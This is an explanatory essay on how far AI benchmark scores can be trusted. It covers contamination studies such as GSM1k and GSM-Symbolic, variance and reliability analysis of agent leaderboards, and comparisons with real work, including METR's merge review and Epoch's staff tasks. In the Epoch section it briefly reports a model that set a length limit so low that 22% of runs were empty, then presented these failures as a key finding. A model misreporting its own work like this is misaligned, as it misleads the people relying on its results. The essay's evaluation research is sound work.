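Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a benchmark's items. If it would score 50% without memorisation, it scores 60% on the benchmark and drops ten points on new items. If it would score 95% without memorisation, it scores 96% and drops one point. A strong model can therefore have memorised a fifth of a benchmark and show almost no drop on new items.

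Harder items also lower models' scores by different amounts. Under Rasch's model, making a test one unit harder can lower one system's score by 23 points and the score of another, near the ceiling, by only 7, even without contamination. A model with a true success rate of 85% on two sets of about 1,200 items each will often score two points higher on one set by chance, and a gap must reach nearly three points to be statistically significant.

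A large new test reduces the effect of chance on scores, but researchers still need a control to separate contamination from difficulty, such as a model that finished training before the old benchmark came out. If the suspect model drops by nine points and a control with a similar original score drops by four, the new items were probably harder, and the other five points need another explanation.

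### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied much of this design to GSM8K. The team, at Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models, after showing them three GSM8K examples of the intended difficulty. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these to match the sizes of GSM8K's answers, and called the result GSM1k.

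They checked the difficulty of the new problems in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak because such early models solve so few of these problems that their scores could barely fall even if the new ones were harder.

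The team tested dozens of models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Phi. The largest drops were about 8 points, too large to be due to chance on a test of this size. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new one. If the new problems were harder, that still wouldn't easily explain why models with similar GSM8K scores dropped by such different amounts.

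Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by measuring how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models more likely to generate it tended to drop further, but the link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (the abstract gives this figure as a squared correlation). The Llemma models, for example, had seen a few GSM8K problems in training but barely dropped. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was among the models that dropped most, although it was not especially likely to generate the test problems. The team suspects that its training taught it the right reasoning for GSM8K without including the problems. Developers can also overfit a benchmark by collecting training data that resembles it, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

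Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop doesn't mean that a model had only memorised answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had kept test problems out of the training data for that model alone. They suspect that stronger models learn enough arithmetic for leaked problems to make little difference, which fits the formula above.

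### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a team mostly at Apple turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-problem test. They also made versions with irrelevant clauses added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

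They tested 25 models, most of them small open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters, along with four from OpenAI. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
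| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |

Most of the drops in the second column are small, and researchers disagree on statistical grounds about whether they are real. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average of the 50 new scores with the original score and found a significant difference for nearly every model. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) used the Mirzadeh paper as a case study and objected that the original score is itself uncertain because it comes from a sample.

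The result depends heavily on the choice of statistical test. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is about 12 standard errors above the average of its 50 new scores. But scores on individual versions of the benchmark have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the original is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which isn't unusual for a single version. The first comparison shows that the model does better with the original wording and numbers than with typical replacements, but it can't establish that the model had memorised them, because the original numbers might be easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that, under their critics' assumptions, the drops aren't significant.

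Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on the average rewrite. If the models' results were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 2,200 tries. But all the models took the same 100 original problems, so one favourable set of numbers would raise most of their scores together. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. This fits contamination, because a memorised answer would still be correct if only the names changed, but it would also happen if the new numbers made the arithmetic slightly harder.

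The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't reason logically. But some of the items are questionable. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a sensible person might think the donation was supposed to affect the answer. o1-preview kept almost all of its accuracy when the extra clauses were relevant, so it could handle longer problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still commonly cite the 2024 paper, but that paper's figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

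### Tests that models can't have seen

Old benchmarks keep leaking, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards publish checks for such leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items.

Another approach is to use problems that are newer than the model. The AIME has new problems every year, so a model that finished training before this year's exam can't have learned from it. A lower score than on last year's exam isn't proof of contamination, because this year's may be harder. An evaluator can compare two models that both finished training before this year's exam, only one of which could have seen last year's. If that model's score drops more, it may have benefited from last year's problems. But with only 30 problems per year, the standard error of the difference between the drops is about 15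 points for two models that score around 80%, unless pairing their results by problem reduces it, so only a very large benefit would be detectable.

Testers can also keep the items secret. Zhang and colleagues initially withheld GSM1k, but they had to send the problems to companies' servers to test commercial models. They kept a few more problems in reserve in case those leaked. Testers can go further by sequestering the test set and bringing the model to the data. NIST launched a programme that does this, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), data providers submit an original dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST hopes to cover hundreds of tasks but started with three tests and results from one model. The first tests use data on quantum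 dots, genomics and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes them as tests for models that handle both images and text.

Keeping test items secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones, as FutureHouse did in Humanity's Last Exam. Secrecy does not make the items representative either. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on AITE's tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks".

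### Do rankings survive better than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks the benchmarks of the ImageNet era were useful mainly for ranking models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts most of the usual complaints, including that researchers may overfit to tests and that results often don't transfer to the real world. In his essay announcing the book (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he writes that accuracies don't replicate even on similar datasets, while rankings do "to a surprising degree". He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

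The results of Recht and colleagues support this, and Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Since each model was trained on the new data before the test, this is evidence about designs rather than about already trained models.

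In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares such a benchmark to a bad thermometer that is still a good compass, but calls the 2019 result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem". The result shows that a ranking of models can hold on new, harder images, but it may not hold if developers have trained for a test to different degrees.

Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8K, so they would have lost ground to models with similar GSM8K scores that held steady. The changes in ranking at the top of GSM-Symbolic are less convincing. Among the models in its table, o1-preview fell from first on the original problems to third on the rewritten ones, but its original lead was one problem out of 100. Harder versions can also separate models that had tied. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 95% on the original problems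 but were nearly 16 points apart once the problems had two more clauses.

Rankings are even less stable from one language benchmark to another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that the usual rankings carried over poorly between benchmarks. The rankings became much more consistent when every model first trained on the same material for each benchmark. Without this shared training, as Hardt's essay explains, a worse model may come out ahead because it "crammed better for the test". Equal preparation helps a researcher see which model has more potential, but someone choosing a model to use as it is needs to know how it performs without the extra training, and that ranking may differ.

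Hardt's essay also notes that adding weak models can change a ranking that combines many tasks. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two, loses to it on the third, and leads overall. Two weaker models then join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead even though neither model's answers have changed.

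Hardt's claim therefore holds best for models trained on the same data for the same task, which was normal for ImageNet but is rare among today's language models.

### What a new draw repeats

When researchers follow the original recipe exactly, the old and new scores contain the same selection bias, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference reflects run-to-run error, item-sampling error and any contamination or tuning, but it does not measure how well the recipe represents the target domain.

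In the earlier example, the benchmark had too many hard tasks, and system B scored about nine points higher than system A, although A is slightly better over the target domain. A second benchmark made in the same way would produce almost the same scores, with B again about nine points ahead.

GSM1k has the same basic arithmetic, whole-number answers and typical answer sizes as GSM8K, so a model that does badly on awkward numbers could still do well on both. The new ImageNet photographs came from Flickr and were found using the original search methods, so they probably share much of the old set's bias towards American scenes.

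Changing how problems are written can show what the original benchmark left out. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on rewritten problems and 63.1% on those with an irrelevant clause. No number of ordinary GSM8K problems would have exposed this difference. Calculating a target success rate from these figures requires knowing how often the problems people bring to a model contain irrelevant details. If a fifth of them do, GPT-4o's rate is about 89%, and if half do, it is 79%. The experiment doesn't measure how common such details are, because Mirzadeh and colleagues added the irrelevant clauses themselves.

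## What re-analysis of score tables shows

Each leaderboard average summarises a table of which systems solved which items. Researchers who have the table can re-analyse it with little extra work and learn more about the benchmark without new items. Some re-analyses measure how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between systems. Others look for groups of items that the same systems tend to solve, because these groups are evidence about how many distinct abilities the benchmarks measure.

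### Where the variation in agent scores comes from

Educational testers have used generalizability theory since the 1970s to split the variation in scores by source. In an essay exam, the sources are the students, the questions, the markers and their interactions. An interaction is a departure from what the separate sources would predict, such as when a marker is harsh with only one student. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that has memorised one question, and so scores higher on it than the model's ability and the question's difficulty would suggest.

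Agents add another source of variation, because each one consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Nine are from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a group at Princeton runs, and 13 are from a smaller collection, the Harbor Index. On the Princeton leaderboard, agents rebook flights for a simulated customer, reproduce results from scientific papers, and find out which gyms near a New York park have classes before 7 a.m. Its table holds 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, each marked as a pass or a fail. (A model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.)

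The variation in these single results breaks down as follows, on the log-odds scale that item response models use:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some tasks are harder than others in the same benchmark | 32.8% |
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 25.9% |
| Leftover variation in single results | 23.6% |
| Some scaffolds suit particular tasks | 5.2% |
| Some models are better throughout | 3.3% |
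| Some scaffolds suit particular benchmarks | 2.6% |
| Some scaffolds are better throughout | 2.0% |
| Some models suit particular benchmarks | 2.0% |
| Some model-and-scaffold pairs suit particular benchmarks | 1.4% |
| Some models suit particular scaffolds | 0.9% |
| Some models suit particular tasks | 0.4% |

Well over half of the variation comes from the difficulty of tasks and benchmarks, and only about 3% from lasting differences between models. The leftover row combines luck with real quirks, such as a model that can do a certain task only in a certain scaffold. Only repeated attempts at the same task could separate the two, and this table has few.

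Srinivasan (August 2026) got a similar result. The agent itself accounted for under 3% of the variance, and the interaction between agents and tasks accounted for 7% to 23%. The interaction looks larger than in the table above, but its size depends on the estimation method. When Hardy and colleagues fitted the same data a second time, using a Bayesian method, the rows for models and scaffolds that suit particular tasks together made up about 9% of the variance.

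Most of the variation in scores can come from differences between very similar tasks. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure computer networks, generates several versions of each task from a template. Differences between versions of the same template accounted for a median of 56.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between broad categories of task for only 5.7%. The ranking of the eight agents was still fairly stable across groups of tasks.

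### Small shares and reliable rankings

A ranking can be sound even if lasting differences between systems make up only 3% of the variation, because the shares describe single results and rankings use averages over many tasks. The reliability of a ranking is the share of variation in those averages that reflects lasting differences:

reliability = S / (S + N/n)

Here S is the variance from lasting differences between the systems, N is the variance in single results that can change the systems' order, and n is the number of tasks. Task difficulty doesn't appear in the formula, because a hard task lowers the score of every system that attempts it.

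Suppose S is 3% of the variance in single results, N is 60% and task difficulty is the remaining 37%. The reliability is then 0.05 with one task, 0.5 with 20 and 0.83 with 100. The correlation between the observed scores and the lasting differences is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.91 with 100 tasks.

Srinivasan's figure of under 3% is therefore compatible with the high reliabilities that Hardy and colleagues report. They estimated a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems on the nine Princeton benchmarks, where each system is a fixed pairing of a model and a scaffold. The shares in the table above give almost the same range. Anything that makes one system better than another on a given benchmark counts as signal, and the six rows of this kind add up to 12.2%. The leftover row and the two rows for particular tasks count as noise and add up to 29.2%.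 The formula then gives 0.93 for 33 tasks and 0.99 for 307, the sizes of the smallest and largest of the nine benchmarks.

These figures apply to how the systems rank. Their scores were substantially less reliable on every benchmark, because another set of tasks might have been easier for all the systems. A claim that a system scores above a threshold such as 50% therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim about its rank.

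A single reliability figure is also an average over all the systems in the table, and it can be much too high for the best of them. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the reliability at each level of ability, 1 − 1/(I × V), where I is the test information and V is the variance of ability among the systems. In the earlier example of a hundred easy items of difficulty 0, if abilities have a standard deviation of 2, the reliability is 0.99 for systems of ability 0 but only 0.62 for those of ability 5, which solve nearly every item.

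### Ranking models instead of systems

Someone choosing a finished agent needs a ranking of complete systems. A claim that one model is better than another is wider, since it should still hold if both models move to a different scaffold. For that claim, an advantage that a model has only in one scaffold is noise. Within one benchmark, the reliability becomes

reliability = M / (M + MS/s + MT/n + E/(n × s))

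where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, MS from models suiting particular scaffolds, MT from models suiting particular tasks, and E is the leftover variance. The number of tasks is n, and s is the number of scaffolds that each model runs in.

By this stricter standard, reliability on the same nine benchmarks ranges from 0.148 for Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, to 0.841 for CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks that involve reproducing published results.

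As the number of tasks grows, the last two terms of the formula shrink towards zero, but MS/s does not change. The reliability can therefore never exceed

ceiling = M / (M + MS/s)

Extra tasks can raise the reliability by at most this ceiling multiplied by the share of the variation in the models' averages that comes from the last two terms. On Online-Mind2Web, the 300 tasks have cut that share to about 3%, so unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. A ceiling of 0.153 means that the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds is more than five times the variance from lasting differences between the models. The largest gain from unlimited tasks on any of the nine benchmarks is 0.097.

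Adding scaffolds can raise reliability beyond the limit reached by adding tasks. In the table's pooled shares, a model's lasting advantage within one benchmark makes up 5.3% of the variance (the rows for models that are better throughout and for models that suit particular benchmarks, combined), and advantages in particular scaffolds make up 2.3%. With these shares, the reliability of 50 tasks in one scaffold is 0.66. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.70, while running the same 50 tasks in a second scaffold raises it to 0.79.

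Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree under two different scaffolds. The estimates run from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where 1 is perfect agreement. They estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. A new scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves even if the agent's overall score stays the same.

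Other parts of an agent's set-up can matter as much. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the model, the budget and the information that agents received about each of four tasks. Information had the largest effect on every task, clearly larger than the choice of model. Across the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others when repeated unchanged.

The height of each ceiling is uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks was run with only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The scaffolds are also not a random sample. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear in only one benchmark. A wider collection might show more or less disagreement. The argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on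 these estimates, because the formula implies one whenever models differ in how well they suit different scaffolds.

The ceiling also depends on which models are being compared. If they are all about equally good, M is small and the reliability is low, however good the benchmark is. The same benchmark may rank a more varied group well.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

Whole benchmarks can be treated as another source of variation. A claim that one model is the better agent in general should hold on benchmarks that nobody has run yet, so an advantage confined to one benchmark now counts as noise too. With b benchmarks and n tasks in total, the formula becomes

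reliability = M / (M + MB/b + MS/s + MBS/(b × s) + MT/n + E/(n × s))

MB is the variance from models suiting particular benchmarks, and MBS is the equivalent for model-and-scaffold pairs. M now includes only differences that persist across benchmarks. Spreading the same n tasks over more benchmarks shrinks the two terms that contain b and leaves the others unchanged.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The shares in the table give similar figures. With 450 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 0.43 if all come from one benchmark and 0.71 if 50 tasks come from each of the nine. A second scaffold, which doubles the number of attempts, would raise these to 0.51 and 0.81.

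Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, but running 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and be enough for a reliability of about 0.71. The Harbor Index data support the same general pattern, although they cover only nine models and very few tasks per benchmark.

An extra benchmark improves reliability only if models score differently on it. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability more than removing any other single benchmark, though it is one of the smaller sets by number of tasks. It had the widest range of model scores, and much of the information that distinguished the models came from a single scaffold built for that benchmark.

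Hardy and colleagues also compared two rankings of the models, one based on plain average scores and the other on the estimated lasting differences, with results on four outside benchmarks. On average, the plain ranking put about 73% of pairs of models in the same order as the outside benchmark, and the adjusted ranking about 89%. The adjusted ranking matched better on all four, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the interval for each improvement includes zero. Even in the adjusted ranking, the odds that one model was better than its neighbour often remained close to 50-50.

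### One ability or several

Anyone who ranks models across benchmarks assumes that part of a model's performance carries over from one benchmark to the next. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for this shared part in the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face published results for more than 4,000 openly available models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks are IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks), the hardest problems from MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects).

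The researchers used factor analysis, which explains correlations between items by a few hidden abilities, called factors. They repeatedly drew samples of items from each benchmark, fitted six possible structures and averaged the results:

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations | Accuracy on held-out answers | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
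| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| One general ability acting through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| One general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| One general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Lower is better in the first and last numeric columns. The middle column is the chance that the fitted structure gives a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last structure fits the correlations best but predicts held-out answers badly, which suggests it has fitted noise. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues prefer a structure with one general ability and six unrelated specific ones, which does well in all three columns.

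The evidence for the general ability comes almost entirely from the correlations. If the six abilities were unrelated, a model's results on MATH would give no information about its results on GPQA, but in this table they do. Predictions of held-out answers add little evidence, because assuming six unrelated abilities predicts them just as well as assuming a general ability by the measure in the middle column, and only slightly worse by the measure in the last.

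A single general ability isn't enough to explain models' scores. Instruction tuning was associated with a large gain in the ability specific to IFEval and a loss in the ability specific to MuSR, though the MuSR estimate was much less stable. Averaging the two benchmarks would partly hide both changes.

Some pairs of items, including pairs from different benchmarks, are more closely correlated than any of the six structures can explain. The more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers shuffled the items at random among the benchmarks, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to which items belong together. Such leftover correlations also reduce the independent information in the items, as the shared passages did in DROP.

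Ranking models by general ability instead of by plain average changes the top of the leaderboard most. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86 across all models, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1% when the researchers ranked by general ability.

### Reading the general factor

A general factor is the best statistical support for generalizing from a benchmark score. If one ability lies behind most results, a good score on a few benchmarks is evidence of good performance on others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models from a previous version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, so scores on one accounted for about 53% of the variation in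 scores on the other. A single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in all the results.

These correlations come from groups that include very weak and very strong models, so they are less useful for comparing close rivals. Suppose a narrower group of models has scores on one benchmark that are a quarter as spread out as those of the whole group. If the trend and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation with another benchmark drops from 0.73 to about 0.26. A two-point lead over a similar model on one benchmark is then weak evidence of how the two will compare on another.

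Kearns's more basic objection is that the general factor may be a stand-in for model size. Larger language models do better on almost every benchmark, so a table that mixes small and large models will contain a general factor even if size is the only thing linking the scores. In one of the studies that Kearns reviews, the factor that explained the most variation in scores correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Hardy, Reuel and colleagues also found a strong and stable link between size and general ability. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of 1.05 units in general ability and 0.52 in the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, but hardly any change in the other five specific abilities.

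To separate size from ability, Kearns built a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences several capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores, with room for error at each step. It also corrects for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Kearns fitted it to the results of 4,395 AI models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. It fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than an existing method that summarises the scores first and adds size afterwards.

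The general factor can be real and still be linked to model size. If extra parameters make a model better at nearly everything, a high score on one benchmark is a good reason to expect high scores on others. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the general factor. Parameter counts leave out the amount and quality of training data, though, so a broader measure of scale might account for more.

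The objection is stronger against claims about particular capabilities. Kearns explains that scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If all three correlate equally well, a high mathematics score is evidence that the model is good overall, but not that it has a separate ability called mathematical reasoning. Ilić and Gignac tried to group the leaderboard's tasks under abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit.

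Shared origins could also produce a general factor. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adapted or merged versions of a few base models and inherit the same strengths and weaknesses. Developers also often add mathematics, code and general knowledge to their training data together. A model trained for only one kind of task could break correlations that had held across all earlier models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues found that the submitter's identity explained about 9% of the variation in benchmark scores, more than the model's architecture and type of tuning combined. They treat this as a sign of unrecorded differences in training.

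The benchmarks may be too alike as well. All six on this leaderboard are text-only, and Hugging Face ran them with the same software. For BIG-Bench Hard, it presented every task as multiple choice and took the option the model rated most probable as its answer. Some of what looks like general ability could be skill with this format. The preferred structure is also known to exaggerate the general factor in data from people, and nobody has established whether it does so for language models.

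For these reasons, the general factor supports broad conclusions about capability mainly for large differences between models and for new tasks that resemble those in the table. Comparisons between agents need extra caution because the factor studies tested language models without scaffolds, which can change how models rank.

### Tasks that no benchmark contains

The formula for spreading tasks over benchmarks treats the nine benchmarks as a sample from a wider population. As the number of benchmarks, b, grows, the estimate approaches a model's performance in that population, which may differ from its performance in the target domain. Hardy and colleagues note this limitation in their own results.

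A bias that every benchmark shares is especially hard to detect by re-analyzing score tables, because it produces no variation between benchmarks. If all benchmark makers leave out tasks that a program can't grade, the table contains no scores from which to estimate how models would do on them. Even fields that are covered, but only by a few benchmarks, such as management and law, would have almost no influence on the result.

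If nine large benchmarks all had the surplus of hard tasks from the earlier example, they would all rank system B above system A, even though A is better over the whole domain. The estimated reliability of that ranking would be close to 1.

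## How benchmark scores compare with real work

Researchers can find biases that benchmarks share by comparing scores with real work. A few groups have done this by giving AI systems work that somebody needed done, or by asking the people who normally receive such work to judge what the systems produce. In most of these comparisons, the systems look worse at real work than on benchmarks, but in some they clearly look better.

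### Code that passes the tests

A model solves a SWE-bench Verified task if its code passes the stored tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the code and decides whether to merge it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had been passed by 265 of the changes. The sample covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full benchmark. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

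Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, although they rated the average one as about 90% of the way to an acceptable change. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a score of 100% means that maintainers accepted the model's solutions as often as the human ones.

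On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points higher than their acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and would have had its code merged on about 23%. The maintainers would have accepted about four in ten of the changes that passed, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones. METR itself says that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing changes even after the adjustment.

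The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing changes. Some changes passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs. Others fixed the problem but broke something else in the project. The rest worked but were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, although its test results were nearly the same as Claude Opus 4's (61 tasks passed to 60). When METR converted the results into time horizons, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4 by the tests (39 minutes to 35) but behind by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes to 4). These horizons are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

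Both sets of results come from the same tasks, so the gap is due to the scoring rule.

The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks that projects normally run, which made the review less realistic. METR also found that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was weak. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only record-setting models.

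### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI changed the tasks as well as the scoring. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work in October 2026. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

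Epoch graded the models' work against the standards it sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. They warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employer would need someone who could spot that mistake, which takes much of the skill that automation was meant to replace.

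In November, Hong reported results for six models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and were poor at identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved the problem.

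GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on the tasks.

A single index number can hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by field and gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Which of two such models does better in a workplace depends on the work done there. In the same month, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis got a different winner from Epoch's, using a test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on this test, though it calls the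 model bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and left out others such as government and real estate.

### Freelance projects

Measured by hours of human work, the largest of these comparisons uses jobs that freelancers had already completed. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork. They dropped categories unsuitable for a benchmark, such as local photography (which is physical), search-engine optimisation (whose results take time to appear) and back-end programming (which judges can't easily inspect in a web viewer). They advertised in the remaining 43 and collected 550 past projects from 358 experienced freelancers, paying them an average of $41 per project.

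Further checks removed projects that required human interaction or used file formats that the viewer couldn't display. With some additions from outside Upwork, the index had 240 projects in 23 of the categories. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

Human judges decide whether the AI system's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

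The judges reportedly agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The figure is therefore better evidence that the judges could recognise failures than that they would agree on which work was good enough.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most economically valuable remote work was "far beyond" the capabilities of current agents. That conclusion was out of date within 13 months. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and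 Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

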